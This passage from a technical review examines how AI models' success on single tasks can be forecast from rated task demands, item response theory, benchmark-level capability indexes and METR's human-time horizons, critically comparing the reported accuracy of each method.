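In this formula $\theta$ is the system's propensity and $\sigma$ is the standard logistic function. The other two terms depend on half the width of the band, $r = (b_u - b_l)/2$, and on a basic steepness $a$:

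$$a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1, \qquad A = \sigma(a'r)^{-2}$$

In the money example, the band of suitable risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With $a = 1$, a system at the middle of the band, −1, is certain to succeed. A system at the upper edge has a 54% chance of success, and one at 2 has a 17% chance.

The two adjustments correct the formula for narrow bands. Suppose a system has to pick the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, so the band is narrow, but an unbiased system should still always choose correctly. Without the adjustments, a system in the middle of a band one unit wide would have only a 39% chance of success. If the blue pot held $200, the band would be wider because only a strong preference for red would cause a mistake. When the upper limit goes to infinity, more of the propensity never does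 harm, and the formula becomes an ordinary ability curve.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics for four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and a readiness to answer questions about unfamiliar subjects. GPT-4.1 used the rubrics to estimate each item's band on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers wrote easy multiple-choice test questions with three options. Two options match opposite biases, and no strongly biased system should choose the third. Because the questions are easy, a wrong answer is more likely to come from a bias than from a lack of ability.

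They then pushed models from six families in each direction. According to the paper, they could measure how far each propensity had shifted and how this affected the models' results. Propensities estimated on one benchmark also predicted behaviour on tasks not used to estimate them, and propensities and abilities together gave better predictions than either alone.

Pushing a model toward caution and observing how its choices change is closer to a causal test than comparing different models on existing items. But the researchers designed these questions so that propensities would decide the outcome. They say other factors usually dominate performance on typical datasets, so the effect of propensities on ordinary work may be much smaller and harder to measure.

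## Predicting success on single new tasks from their demands

An ability profile shows where a model is strong or weak, but someone who wants to give it a particular task needs the probability that it will succeed. Zhou and colleagues estimate this probability with a separate model, called an assessor. The assessor's inputs for each item are its 18 demand levels and its unguessability.

### Building the assessor

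An evaluator can build one in four steps:

1. Run the AI system on the annotated items in the ADeLe battery and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Train a classifier to predict success or failure on an item from its 19 numbers.
3. Have a language model rate the new item with the same rubrics.
4. Give the new item's numbers to the classifier, which returns a probability of success.

The AI system doesn't have to attempt the new item, and the classifier never receives its text.

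ADeLe's classifier is a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree is built from a different random sample of past results and sorts items into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the logic level is above 2. To forecast success on a new item, the forest averages the success rates of the groups in which the trees place it.

For example, one tree might put the medical question from the earlier table in a group of items that need applied sciences above level 4 and natural sciences above level 3. If the model solved 40% of the items in that group, the tree's forecast would be 40%. The researchers also tuned how many items a group must hold before a tree may split it further, choosing from 2, 50 and 200. Smaller groups fit the past results more closely, but their success rates are less steady.

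Zhou and colleagues built a separate assessor for each of their 15 models. In the supplement, they also trained one assessor on the results of all 15, with the model's name as an extra input, and it predicted about as well as the separate ones. Neither kind can forecast results for a model that hasn't been run on the battery, so the experiment tests forecasts for new tasks but not for new AI systems.

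### Three assessors compared

The researchers compared this assessor with two others that predict success from the text of the question. The first uses GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, to turn each word into a list of numbers, then averages the lists and feeds the average to a random forest. The second is Meta's small language model Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned (trained further) to make this prediction.

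They tested each assessor in three ways. For the in-distribution test, they split the battery at random into ten parts and forecast each part from the other nine. For the second test they withheld whole tasks from training, and for the third they withheld whole benchmarks. The table gives the AUROC, which measures how well the forecasts separate successes from failures, with the calibration error (ECE) in brackets. Each figure is an average over the 15 models, weighted by their accuracy, so o1 counts about eight times as much as Babbage-002.

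| Assessor | In-distribution | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

These figures come from the March 2025 version. The supplement to the *Nature* version gives nearly identical AUROCs for the demand-based assessor (0.838, 0.811 and 0.747), although two of its captions seem to swap "new tasks" and "new benchmarks".

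On in-distribution items, the fine-tuned Llama separated successes from failures as well as the demand levels did, though its probabilities were less accurate. Forecasts based on demand levels were better on unfamiliar items. On new benchmarks, they were off by about 4 points on average, compared with 12 for Llama's.

The word embeddings were no better than guessing on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, their AUROC was only 0.40, so they tended to rank failures above successes. The test design may explain part of this. Suppose a battery has two equally large benchmarks, and a model solves 90% of one and 30% of the other. A predictor that always forecasts the average success rate in its training data will forecast 30% for the easy benchmark when the tester withholds it, and 90% for the hard one. If the tester then pools the results, the AUROC is 0.19. The effect would be much smaller with twenty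 benchmarks, but it could lower the scores of all three assessors.

Pooling easy and hard tasks can raise the AUROC. The in-distribution test covers 63 tasks, some much easier than others, so part of the 0.84 comes from telling easy tasks from hard ones. A forecast based on the model's average on each task could do that without any rubrics. Those averages don't exist yet for a new benchmark, so the 0.75 is better evidence for the method. A pooled calibration error can also hide forecasts that are too high for one benchmark and too low for another.

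### What the forecasts cost

For each AI model, the demand-based assessor took 4 seconds to train on a laptop processor, and the word-embedding assessor took 160 seconds. Fine-tuning Llama took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. The paper describes this as around six orders of magnitude longer than training the demand-based assessor, but 300 hours is 270,000 times 4 seconds, and the hardware was different.

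These times don't include annotation. GPT-4o had to rate every item in the battery on 18 scales, though evaluators can reuse those ratings for any number of AI systems. It must also rate each new item on all 18 scales, which for a short question may cost more than having the system answer it. The method is more useful when a wrong answer would have serious consequences or when the system takes a long time to run.

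A new AI system also has to be tested on the battery. Zhou and colleagues offer a smaller version with 6,179 items, ADeLe-Light, which leaves out most items whose demands closely resemble those of other items. Testing with it costs about a third as much and produces nearly the same ability profiles, but they recommend the full battery for final results.

### Why new benchmarks are harder to predict

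The demand-based assessor's AUROC fell more on new benchmarks for the reasoning models than for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. It fell from 0.88 in-distribution to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.87 to 0.82 for Llama-3.1-405B. For the reasoning models, it fell from 0.86 to 0.73 for o1-mini and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, and most of this drop occurred in moving from new tasks to new benchmarks.

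Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the battery has gaps. Its tasks come from only 20 benchmarks, and many of these combine demands in ways that the others don't. Their example is ChemLLMBench, whose tasks include designing molecules and predicting chemical reactions. If the tester withholds that benchmark, the assessor has few similar items to learn from. A random forest predicts poorly in this situation because it can only average the results in the group where a new item lands, even if the item is much more demanding than the others there. They expect a battery with better coverage to make forecasts for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks, but this is still a hypothesis.

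Their other explanation is that the battery has too few items that are very hard for the best models. A chart in the supplement shows that the in-distribution assessor gave GPT-4o less than a 40% chance of success on about 3,200 of the 16,108 items, but gave o1 such a low chance on only about 670.

The shortage of hard items can't fully explain the drop, because the in-distribution test had the same shortage and the AUROC for o1 there was 0.85. The shortage may matter more in combination with the gaps. If most of o1's failures come from a few benchmarks, withholding one of them also removes many of those failures from the assessor's training data. Zhou and colleagues could check this by counting each model's failures on each benchmark.

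Some failures are unpredictable for other reasons. A model can guess correctly on a multiple-choice question, or give different answers to the same question on different runs. It may also answer two wordings of a question differently, even though their demand levels are the same. Grading adds errors too. The researchers checked 100 grades by hand and found 98 correct. If graders were wrong on a random 2% of o1's answers, roughly a tenth of its recorded failures would be successes. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that their figures understate how predictable the models are. That is plausible, but these problems also affect the in-distribution test, so they don't explain why new benchmarks are harder to predict.

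### A formula instead of a trained assessor

The supplement also tests a forecast that needs no training beyond the ability profile. It compares the model's ability $a_i$ with the item's demand $d_i$ on each of the 18 scales, turns each gap into a probability, and combines them:

$$S = \left[\frac{1}{19}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^r + g^r\right)\right]^{1/r}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard logistic function and $g$ is the chance of guessing the right answer. The exponent $r$ sets how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. A lower $r$ makes the result depend more on the largest shortfall. Zhou and colleagues tried $r$ values of 0 (a geometric mean), 0.25 and 1 (an ordinary average), and 0.25 gave the best AUROC.

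The formula's average AUROC was 0.76, about the same as the random forest's on new benchmarks. For o1, the formula scored slightly higher, at 0.73 to the forest's 0.71. This comparison favours the formula because its ability estimates come from the same battery whose results it predicts, and the researchers chose the best exponent after seeing the results. But the formula uses only 18 abilities per model, so it can memorise little about individual items. Its success suggests that much of what the forest learns in training doesn't carry over to new benchmarks.

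The formula's probabilities are much less reliable, with an average calibration error of 0.106. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 on every scale and the medical question has four options. The question's demand of 5 for applied sciences would, on its own, give the model a 27% chance of success. The formula gives 77% because the model easily meets most of the other demands, and averaging reduces the effect of the one that matters most. A trained assessor can learn from past results that a large gap in medical knowledge usually leads to failure.

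### How much the rubrics add

Outperforming the word embeddings is weak evidence for the rubrics, because GloVe gives a word the same numbers wherever it appears, and averaging those numbers discards word order. The fine-tuned Llama is a better comparison, but it is much smaller than GPT-4o, which rated the demands. Results in the supplement help separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of using a stronger model to process the questions.

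| Information used for the forecast | AUROC in-distribution | AUROC on new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 annotations, from GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| All 19 annotations, from DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| All 19 annotations, from Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Question text, with fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| One difficulty rating, from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 |

When Llama-3.1-8B rated the items with the rubrics, the demand-based assessor's AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.71. This was only slightly better than the 0.69 Llama reached after fine-tuning on the questions, and fine-tuning did better in-distribution. More than half of the assessor's lead over the fine-tuned Llama on new benchmarks therefore seems to come from having a stronger model rate the items.

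On new benchmarks, even GPT-4o's single difficulty rating did about as well as the fine-tuned Llama. The rubrics do better than that rating, by a larger margin on new tasks (0.81 against 0.70) than on new benchmarks. A fairer test would also compare the rubrics with an embedding from a current language model and with a direct forecast from GPT-4o, given examples of a model's successes and failures.

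GPT-4o was also the easiest model to predict, even when DeepSeek-V3 or Llama rated the items instead of GPT-4o itself, so self-rating is probably not the reason. Item selection may have helped, because the researchers removed items when two graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. This would have made its record of successes and failures cleaner than those of the other models.

### Six dimensions do almost as well

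Zhou and colleagues measured how important each of the 19 inputs was by shuffling its values between items and seeing how much worse the forecasts became. They then built an assessor that used only the six most important: calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability, formal sciences, conceptualisation, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information.

This smaller assessor had an AUROC of 0.81 in-distribution, 0.78 on new tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks. These scores are about 0.03 below the full assessor's on the first two tests and less than 0.01 below on the third, though calibration error on new benchmarks rose from 0.04 to 0.06. For o1, using six inputs raised the AUROC on new benchmarks from 0.71 to 0.74. The researchers think the full assessor may be overfitting, that is, learning patterns peculiar to the training data. Since they chose the six inputs using results from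 the same battery, the smaller assessor may look a little better than it would on entirely new data.

Many demands rise together, so one can stand in for another. Good forecasts therefore don't show that all 19 dimensions are real, separate causes of success. Similarly, the floor area of a house may predict its price almost as well as a full list of its rooms, but we can't learn from it whether buyers care more about the kitchen or the bedrooms.

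Spatio-physical reasoning is an example of a scale that can help a forecast without measuring an ability well. It ranks among the ten most important inputs for the OpenAI models and for the distilled Qwen models. Yet success didn't fall as the spatial level rose on items where this was the dominant demand. The spatial level may help the forest's predictions because it identifies a type of item, such as geometry problems, that is hard for other reasons.

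The 13 dropped inputs may still be useful, even though dropping them caused only a small loss. Few items in the battery need much social understanding, so the scale for it could hardly improve the average, but it might matter a great deal to a company that wants a model to handle customer complaints. The most useful inputs also differ between model families. Natural and applied sciences are in the top ten only for the distilled Qwen models, which fits the finding that small and distilled models know less. Zhou and colleagues argue that a set of dimensions chosen for some benchmarks and models will probably suit others poorly.

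### Replications, newer models and agents

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the single-item experiment. The closest outside work is *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), a Thomson Reuters project that shares no authors with ADeLe. *Scales++* used 16 of the scales to forecast a model's score on a whole benchmark from its results on a small part of it.

GPT-4o first rates every item's demands, and a program groups items with similar ratings. The evaluator runs the model on one item from each group and weights the result by the size of the group. To improve the estimate, Bean and colleagues also fit a success curve for each scale to the model's answers and use the curves to forecast its results on the items the model hasn't tried. With 0.25% of the items from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, the average error was 3.2 points.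 With 2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, it was 2.9 points, which would be more than a quarter of the score of a model that gets 10%.

This is good evidence that the demand levels are useful outside the group that created them, but it doesn't replicate ADeLe's forecasts for single items. Errors on single items can cancel out in a total. If the forecasts are 20 points too high for half of a benchmark's items and 20 points too low for the other half, the forecast of the overall score will still be right.

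The study of propensities by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shares several authors with ADeLe, so it isn't an independent check either.

Nobody seems to have published a test of ADeLe's assessor on models released in 2026. Such a test would need harder items, because a model that solved 95% of the current battery would leave the assessor only about 800 failures to train on, or about 13 per task.

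No published study seems to have tested ADeLe's assessor on AI agents either. Every item in the battery is a text question with an answer that another model can check, and the researchers excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones. An agent's task is often much harder to rate from its description. A request to fix a bug may be one sentence long, but its demands depend on thousands of lines of code that the annotator hasn't seen. The agent's tools can also change what the task requires, since a search engine reduces the need for knowledge and a calculator reduces the need for arithmetic. An evaluator would have to give the annotator access to the code and a description of the tools, then check whether the resulting ratings still predict success.

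## Predicting success from the results of other models

An evaluator who can't rate a task's demands may still know how other AI systems did on it. If nineteen systems failed a programming problem, a twentieth will probably fail too, even if nobody can say what makes the problem hard. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models, makes this kind of forecast by estimating the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together from a table of successes and failures. Testing organisations use it for exams such as the SAT, the American college admissions test.

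### One number for the system and one for the item

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each system $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each item $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

This is the equation of the basic mixed model described earlier, except that a higher $\beta$ means a harder item. Here are the forecasts for two systems and two items:

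| | Easy item ($\beta = -1$) | Hard item ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong system ($\theta = 1$) | 88% | 50% |
| Weak system ($\theta = -1$) | 50% | 12% |

The hard item is two units harder than the easy one, which divides any system's odds of success by $e^2$, or about 7.4. An evaluator can use this ratio to fill gaps in the table, such as when nobody has run the weak system on the hard item. The strong system's odds are 7.4 to 1 on the easy item and 1 to 1 on the hard one. The weak system's odds are 1 to 1 on the easy item, so they should be 1 to 7.4 on the hard one, a 12% chance of success.

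Real tables mostly record a single pass or failure for each system on each item, so the software has to infer the abilities and difficulties from many systems and items at once. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any forecast, so the evaluator also has to choose a zero point.

### Giving a new item a difficulty

Like the mixed model, plain IRT has no difficulty estimate for an item that no system has attempted, so for such an item it can only forecast the system's average success rate.

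The repair is to predict the difficulty from a description of the item:

$$\hat\beta_j = w^\top f_j + c$$

Here $f_j$ is a list of numbers that describe the item (its features), $w$ is a list of weights and $c$ is a constant. The evaluator first fits plain IRT to the items that have results, then looks for weights that reproduce their difficulties. Ridge regression does this by minimising

$$\sum_j (\beta_j - w^\top f_j - c)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

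The second term penalises large weights, so a feature needs good evidence to have much influence. Suppose each one-point increase in solution complexity adds 0.8 to an item's difficulty, each one-point increase in hint level (how much the description gives away) subtracts 0.5, and the constant is −2. A new item with complexity 4 and hint level 1 then has a predicted difficulty of 0.7, and a system with ability 1 has a 57% chance of solving it.

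### Coding agents on new tasks and new benchmarks

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to AI coding agents, using public results from four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro consist mostly of bug fixes, Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and GSO tests whether an agent can make a program run almost as fast as an expert's version.

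Claude Opus 4.6 read each task with its tests and reference solution and rated features such as the specialised knowledge needed, the difficulty of tracing the fault and the complexity of the code change. GPT-5.4 explored the code and rated its size and how widely the fix would spread across it. The researchers started with 28 such ratings and kept 15 that were useful across benchmarks. They also tried embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces from the task and its solution.

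An agent is a language model in a harness, and Ge and colleagues give each part its own ability:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_{\text{model}} + \theta_{\text{harness}} - \beta_j)$$

This makes it possible to forecast results for combinations that nobody has run. In a fit to all four benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 has an ability of 3.33. The harness Claude Code lowers this by 0.71, while the harness Terminus KIRA raises it by 0.73. GSO tasks that at least one agent solved have an average difficulty of 2.91. For a task of that difficulty, the forecast chance of success is 43% with Claude Code and 76% with Terminus KIRA. Forecasts like these may be unreliable because 46 of the 72 harnesses appear only once in the data, which isn't enough to tell whether a good result came from the harness or the model.

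Ge and colleagues tested their predictor in four ways, withholding different results each time. The table gives AUROCs. Where a test involves unseen tasks, the predictor uses the ratings. For new tasks, the simple forecast is the agent's average success rate; for new benchmarks, it is the language model's average; and for new agents, it is the task's average. The last column comes from an IRT model fitted to all the results, including the withheld ones.

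| Withheld from the predictor | Benchmark | Simple forecast | Predictor | IRT with all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| | GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Single responses | SWE-bench Verified | – | 0.939 | 0.945 |
| | SWE-bench Pro | – | 0.870 | 0.919 |
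| | GSO | – | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | – | 0.925 | 0.935 |
| Some agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| A whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

When only individual responses are missing, the forecasts can use other agents' results on the same task, and they are very good on two of the benchmarks. Splitting ability into model and harness made the forecasts at most 0.005 worse than plain IRT in this test.

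The forecasts for new agents are also good, but these agents were new combinations of models and harnesses that had each appeared in the fitting data. The method has no ability estimate for a newly released language model.

Success is much harder to predict on new benchmarks, and Ge and colleagues describe the predicted difficulties for them as a coarse first estimate. Adding embeddings to the ratings helped slightly in most of the tests on new tasks but lowered the AUROC on both withheld benchmarks, to 0.674 and 0.719. The embeddings may reflect wording peculiar to the benchmarks used for fitting.

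Ge and colleagues treat the last column as an upper bound, but it overstates what a forecaster could achieve because that model was given the outcomes it "predicts". On GSO, the AUROC for missing responses was only 0.810 even with other agents' results on the same tasks, so the 0.778 for entirely new tasks is closer to the practical limit than it looks.

A bigger problem for ordinary users is that the ratings draw on the reference solution and the tests, and someone who wants to know whether an agent can fix a bug doesn't have the fix yet. In a separate comparison, Ge and colleagues gave the predictor only the problem description and ratings of the code. The AUROC fell from 0.845 with all the inputs to 0.797 on SWE-bench Verified, and from 0.774 to 0.713 on GSO, where it was no better than the simple forecast based on each agent's average. The method therefore suits benchmark designers, who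 have the solutions, better than companies with unsolved problems.

The probabilities may also be too extreme, which AUROC doesn't measure. The formula treats the predicted difficulty as exact, but errors in it have the same effect as averaging over items of varying difficulty, which lowered an 88% chance to 78% in the mixed-model example.

IRT can also make testing cheaper. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running an agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. They started with the ability that the equation predicts for a new combination of model and harness, then repeatedly chose the task whose outcome was most uncertain. The average error in the estimated ability was 0.79 before the agent had tried any tasks. Testing with randomly chosen tasks took about ten tasks to reach the same error, and their method's advantage had disappeared by about 40 tasks.

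### A high AUROC without knowing the tasks

As with the pooled results described earlier, part of the AUROC in these tests comes from knowing the agents rather than the tasks. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (a rollout is one run of an agent on a task), measured how large that part can be. They collected results from 17 benchmarks in areas including coding, web browsing, cybersecurity, mathematics and office work. Their main analysis covers 5,230 tasks and 497 agents.

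IRT fitted to all these results had an AUROC of 0.937. Krsteski and Meyer then gave every task the same difficulty, and the AUROC was still 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.806, although the forecast for a given model is then the same for every task in a benchmark.

They therefore score the predicted difficulties directly. They put the difficulties in each benchmark on a common scale, then calculate the rank correlation between the difficulties IRT estimates from results and those a ridge regression predicts from task features. These features can be obtained without any agent attempting the task.

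One group of features measures uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the task and writes out its reasoning, and a small open model then goes through that text token by token. At each point the researchers calculate the entropy of the small model's guess about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability it gives to token $v$. Entropy is zero when the small model is certain what comes next, and high when it considers many continuations plausible. The full set of features adds entropies from four more models, the disagreements between them, embeddings and facts about the task's structure.

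| Features | Rank correlation, familiar benchmarks | Rank correlation, left-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

By the conversion used earlier for rankings of systems, a correlation of 0.399 means that the predictor orders about 64% of pairs of tasks correctly, and 0.225 means about 58%. Its predictions on a new benchmark therefore give a little information about which tasks are harder, but not enough to forecast a single result with much confidence.

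More flexible statistical methods didn't improve predictions on new benchmarks. In a further comparison, a random forest had the highest correlation on familiar benchmarks, 0.475, and the lowest on left-out ones, 0.130. Ordinary linear regression had the highest correlation on left-out benchmarks, 0.295, but the standard deviation between benchmarks was 0.23, so its predictions were probably close to useless on some of them.

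The common scale also removes information that a forecaster needs, because it shows whether a task is hard relative to the rest of its benchmark but not whether the benchmark is hard. To get a probability for a task on a new benchmark, a forecaster would have to run a few agents on that benchmark first or estimate its overall difficulty in another way. But Krsteski and Meyer estimate that ranking tasks this way takes only about one twenty-fifth of the tokens needed to run ten agents on every task.

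They also suggest using the predictor's errors to find faulty tasks, and give as examples two SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had discussed in its audit. Agents solved one only 9% of the time, and OpenAI had found that its description left out necessary information. Agents solved the other 72% of the time, and OpenAI had cited it as a case of contamination. Both errors are in the expected direction, but the predictor gave the two problems the same difficulty, 0.05. The difference between them comes entirely from the agents' results, so these examples don't show that the predictor adds anything.

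### The Epoch Capabilities Index

IRT can also treat a whole benchmark as a single item. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed this approach at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and it is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, which corresponds to $\theta$, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$, which is not in the Rasch model, sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Two models that share no benchmarks can still get comparable capability values if other models link the benchmarks they were tested on.

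The current index covers 41 benchmarks. Its scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

Ho and colleagues fitted their version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On average, the equation accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on benchmarks with more than 25. These figures measure how well the equation matches the scores it was fitted to, so forecasts of missing scores would probably be less accurate.

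The prediction errors of Epoch AI's general index follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better. A single number can't represent both a developer's strength in coding and its weakness with images. As a partial remedy, Epoch also publishes indexes for single fields such as mathematics. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, these keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate only the models' capabilities, using benchmarks from that field.

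Like plain IRT, the index can't predict scores on a new benchmark until several models have taken it, because the benchmark's difficulty and slope are estimated from their scores. Even then, if most of them score near zero, it is hard to estimate how much better a model must be to do well, and Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. The index also forecasts only an overall score, so it can't help someone decide which items to give a model.

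### Human working time as difficulty

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a task's difficulty from the time a skilled person needs for it, not from other models' results. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise and ran AI models on the same tasks. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes.

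In the terms of IRT, difficulty is now the logarithm of human time. For a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, the chance of success is

$$P(t) = \sigma\big(a(\ln h - \ln t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^a}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $a$ is the steepness of the curve. The advantage over plain IRT is that a new task needs no results from other models. A forecaster only has to estimate how long it would take a person.

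On its older set of tasks, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the curve. Odds of success are 1 to 1 at 289 minutes and 4 to 1 at 27 minutes, so

$$a = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx 0.58$$

The formula gives the model about a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task. A horizon of almost five hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably do anything shorter, since it fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks. The 71% is also an average over one-hour tasks, so the formula gives the same chance for a task that suits the model as for one that doesn't.

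Human time is only a rough stand-in for how hard a task is for an AI agent. Krsteski and Meyer used IRT difficulties to predict human times for 1,676 tasks, and the predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.42 with the known times. METR could let a task's difficulty for AI models differ from its human time. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says it hasn't explored this option in depth, but thinks it is relatively unlikely to move the results outside the existing error bars.

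### Why long horizons are unreliable

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set at the time. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires enough tasks both shorter and longer than that length. The strongest models solved some of its hardest tasks, so it had too few failures to set an upper limit. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

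The flat curve makes this worse. For Claude Opus 4.5, raising the success rate on tasks near the horizon from 50% to 55% would lengthen the horizon by about 40%. The choice of tasks also affects the horizon. METR calculated that capping task length at 8 hours would lower 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

METR has since changed its tasks. In November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The lengths of the added tasks are estimates of how long people would take, so any errors in them would carry over into the time horizons.

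### Whether horizons carry over to other work

A forecaster who uses a model's time horizon on software tasks to predict its success at other work assumes that tasks that take people equally long are equally hard for the model in both areas. The evidence for this is mixed. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that require seeing the screen, partly because the models perceive images poorly. A model with a five-hour horizon in software might therefore have a horizon of only three to eight minutes on such tasks.

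The time a task takes humans can fail to measure its difficulty for AI models, even within software. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices, which should roughly reflect the hours of work involved. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price on this benchmark and a model's success rate, a result METR says it can't explain. If price is a fair guide to hours, a curve based on hours would not have helped predict which of these jobs a model could do.

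Ho and colleagues, whose capability estimates combine many kinds of test, provide evidence for carry-over. They fitted a line between these estimates and the logarithm of METR's horizons for about 60% of the models METR had tested, then predicted the horizons of the rest. They report an $R^2$ of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 when they used single benchmarks. But, as with Epoch's correlations between benchmarks, much of this agreement may come from the models' wide range of release dates.

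Work that requires judgement seems to be harder for models than work that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's tasks suggest. One would expect this if horizons depend on how clearly a task defines success, because staff probably give AI agents messier jobs than a benchmark does.

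### Scales that depend on other models

The ECI is open to Zhou and colleagues' objection that estimates based on models' results can change when researchers add new models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* confirms that a model's index may shift slightly as new results come in, even if its own results stay the same. Epoch AI also points out that the ECI reflects how hard tasks are on average for AI models, not how hard they are for people.

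In theory, an IRT scale should be fairly stable. If a single ability decided every result, the gap in difficulty between two items would be the same whichever systems took the test, apart from chance variation. A large shift in that gap is therefore a sign that one ability isn't enough to explain the results.

Suppose older models answer a trivia question correctly 80% of the time and a long multiplication 20% of the time. Newer models can use a calculator and get each right 80% of the time. With two items, a standard estimate of the gap in difficulty is the logarithm of the ratio of how often models solve only the trivia question to how often they solve only the multiplication. This is $\ln(0.64/0.04)$, or 2.8, for the older models alone, and $\ln(0.40/0.10)$, or 1.4, for equal numbers of older and newer models. An evaluator who knows only an older model's accuracy on the trivia question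 would correctly forecast 20% for the multiplication using the first estimate, but would forecast 50% using the second.

Rubric-based ratings, like ADeLe's, would stay the same for both questions. Human completion times wouldn't change either, so METR's difficulties don't depend on which models it tests. Predicting difficulty from features doesn't solve the problem, because Ge and colleagues fit their weights to difficulties that come from a population of agents, and the weights can change if the population does.

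Results from other systems can contain information that a rubric misses. If a task's hidden tests reject correct solutions, most agents will fail it and IRT will give it a high difficulty, while a rater who reads the description may think the task is simple. The high difficulty helps forecast that the next agent will fail, but it would be wrong to attribute that failure to a lack of ability.

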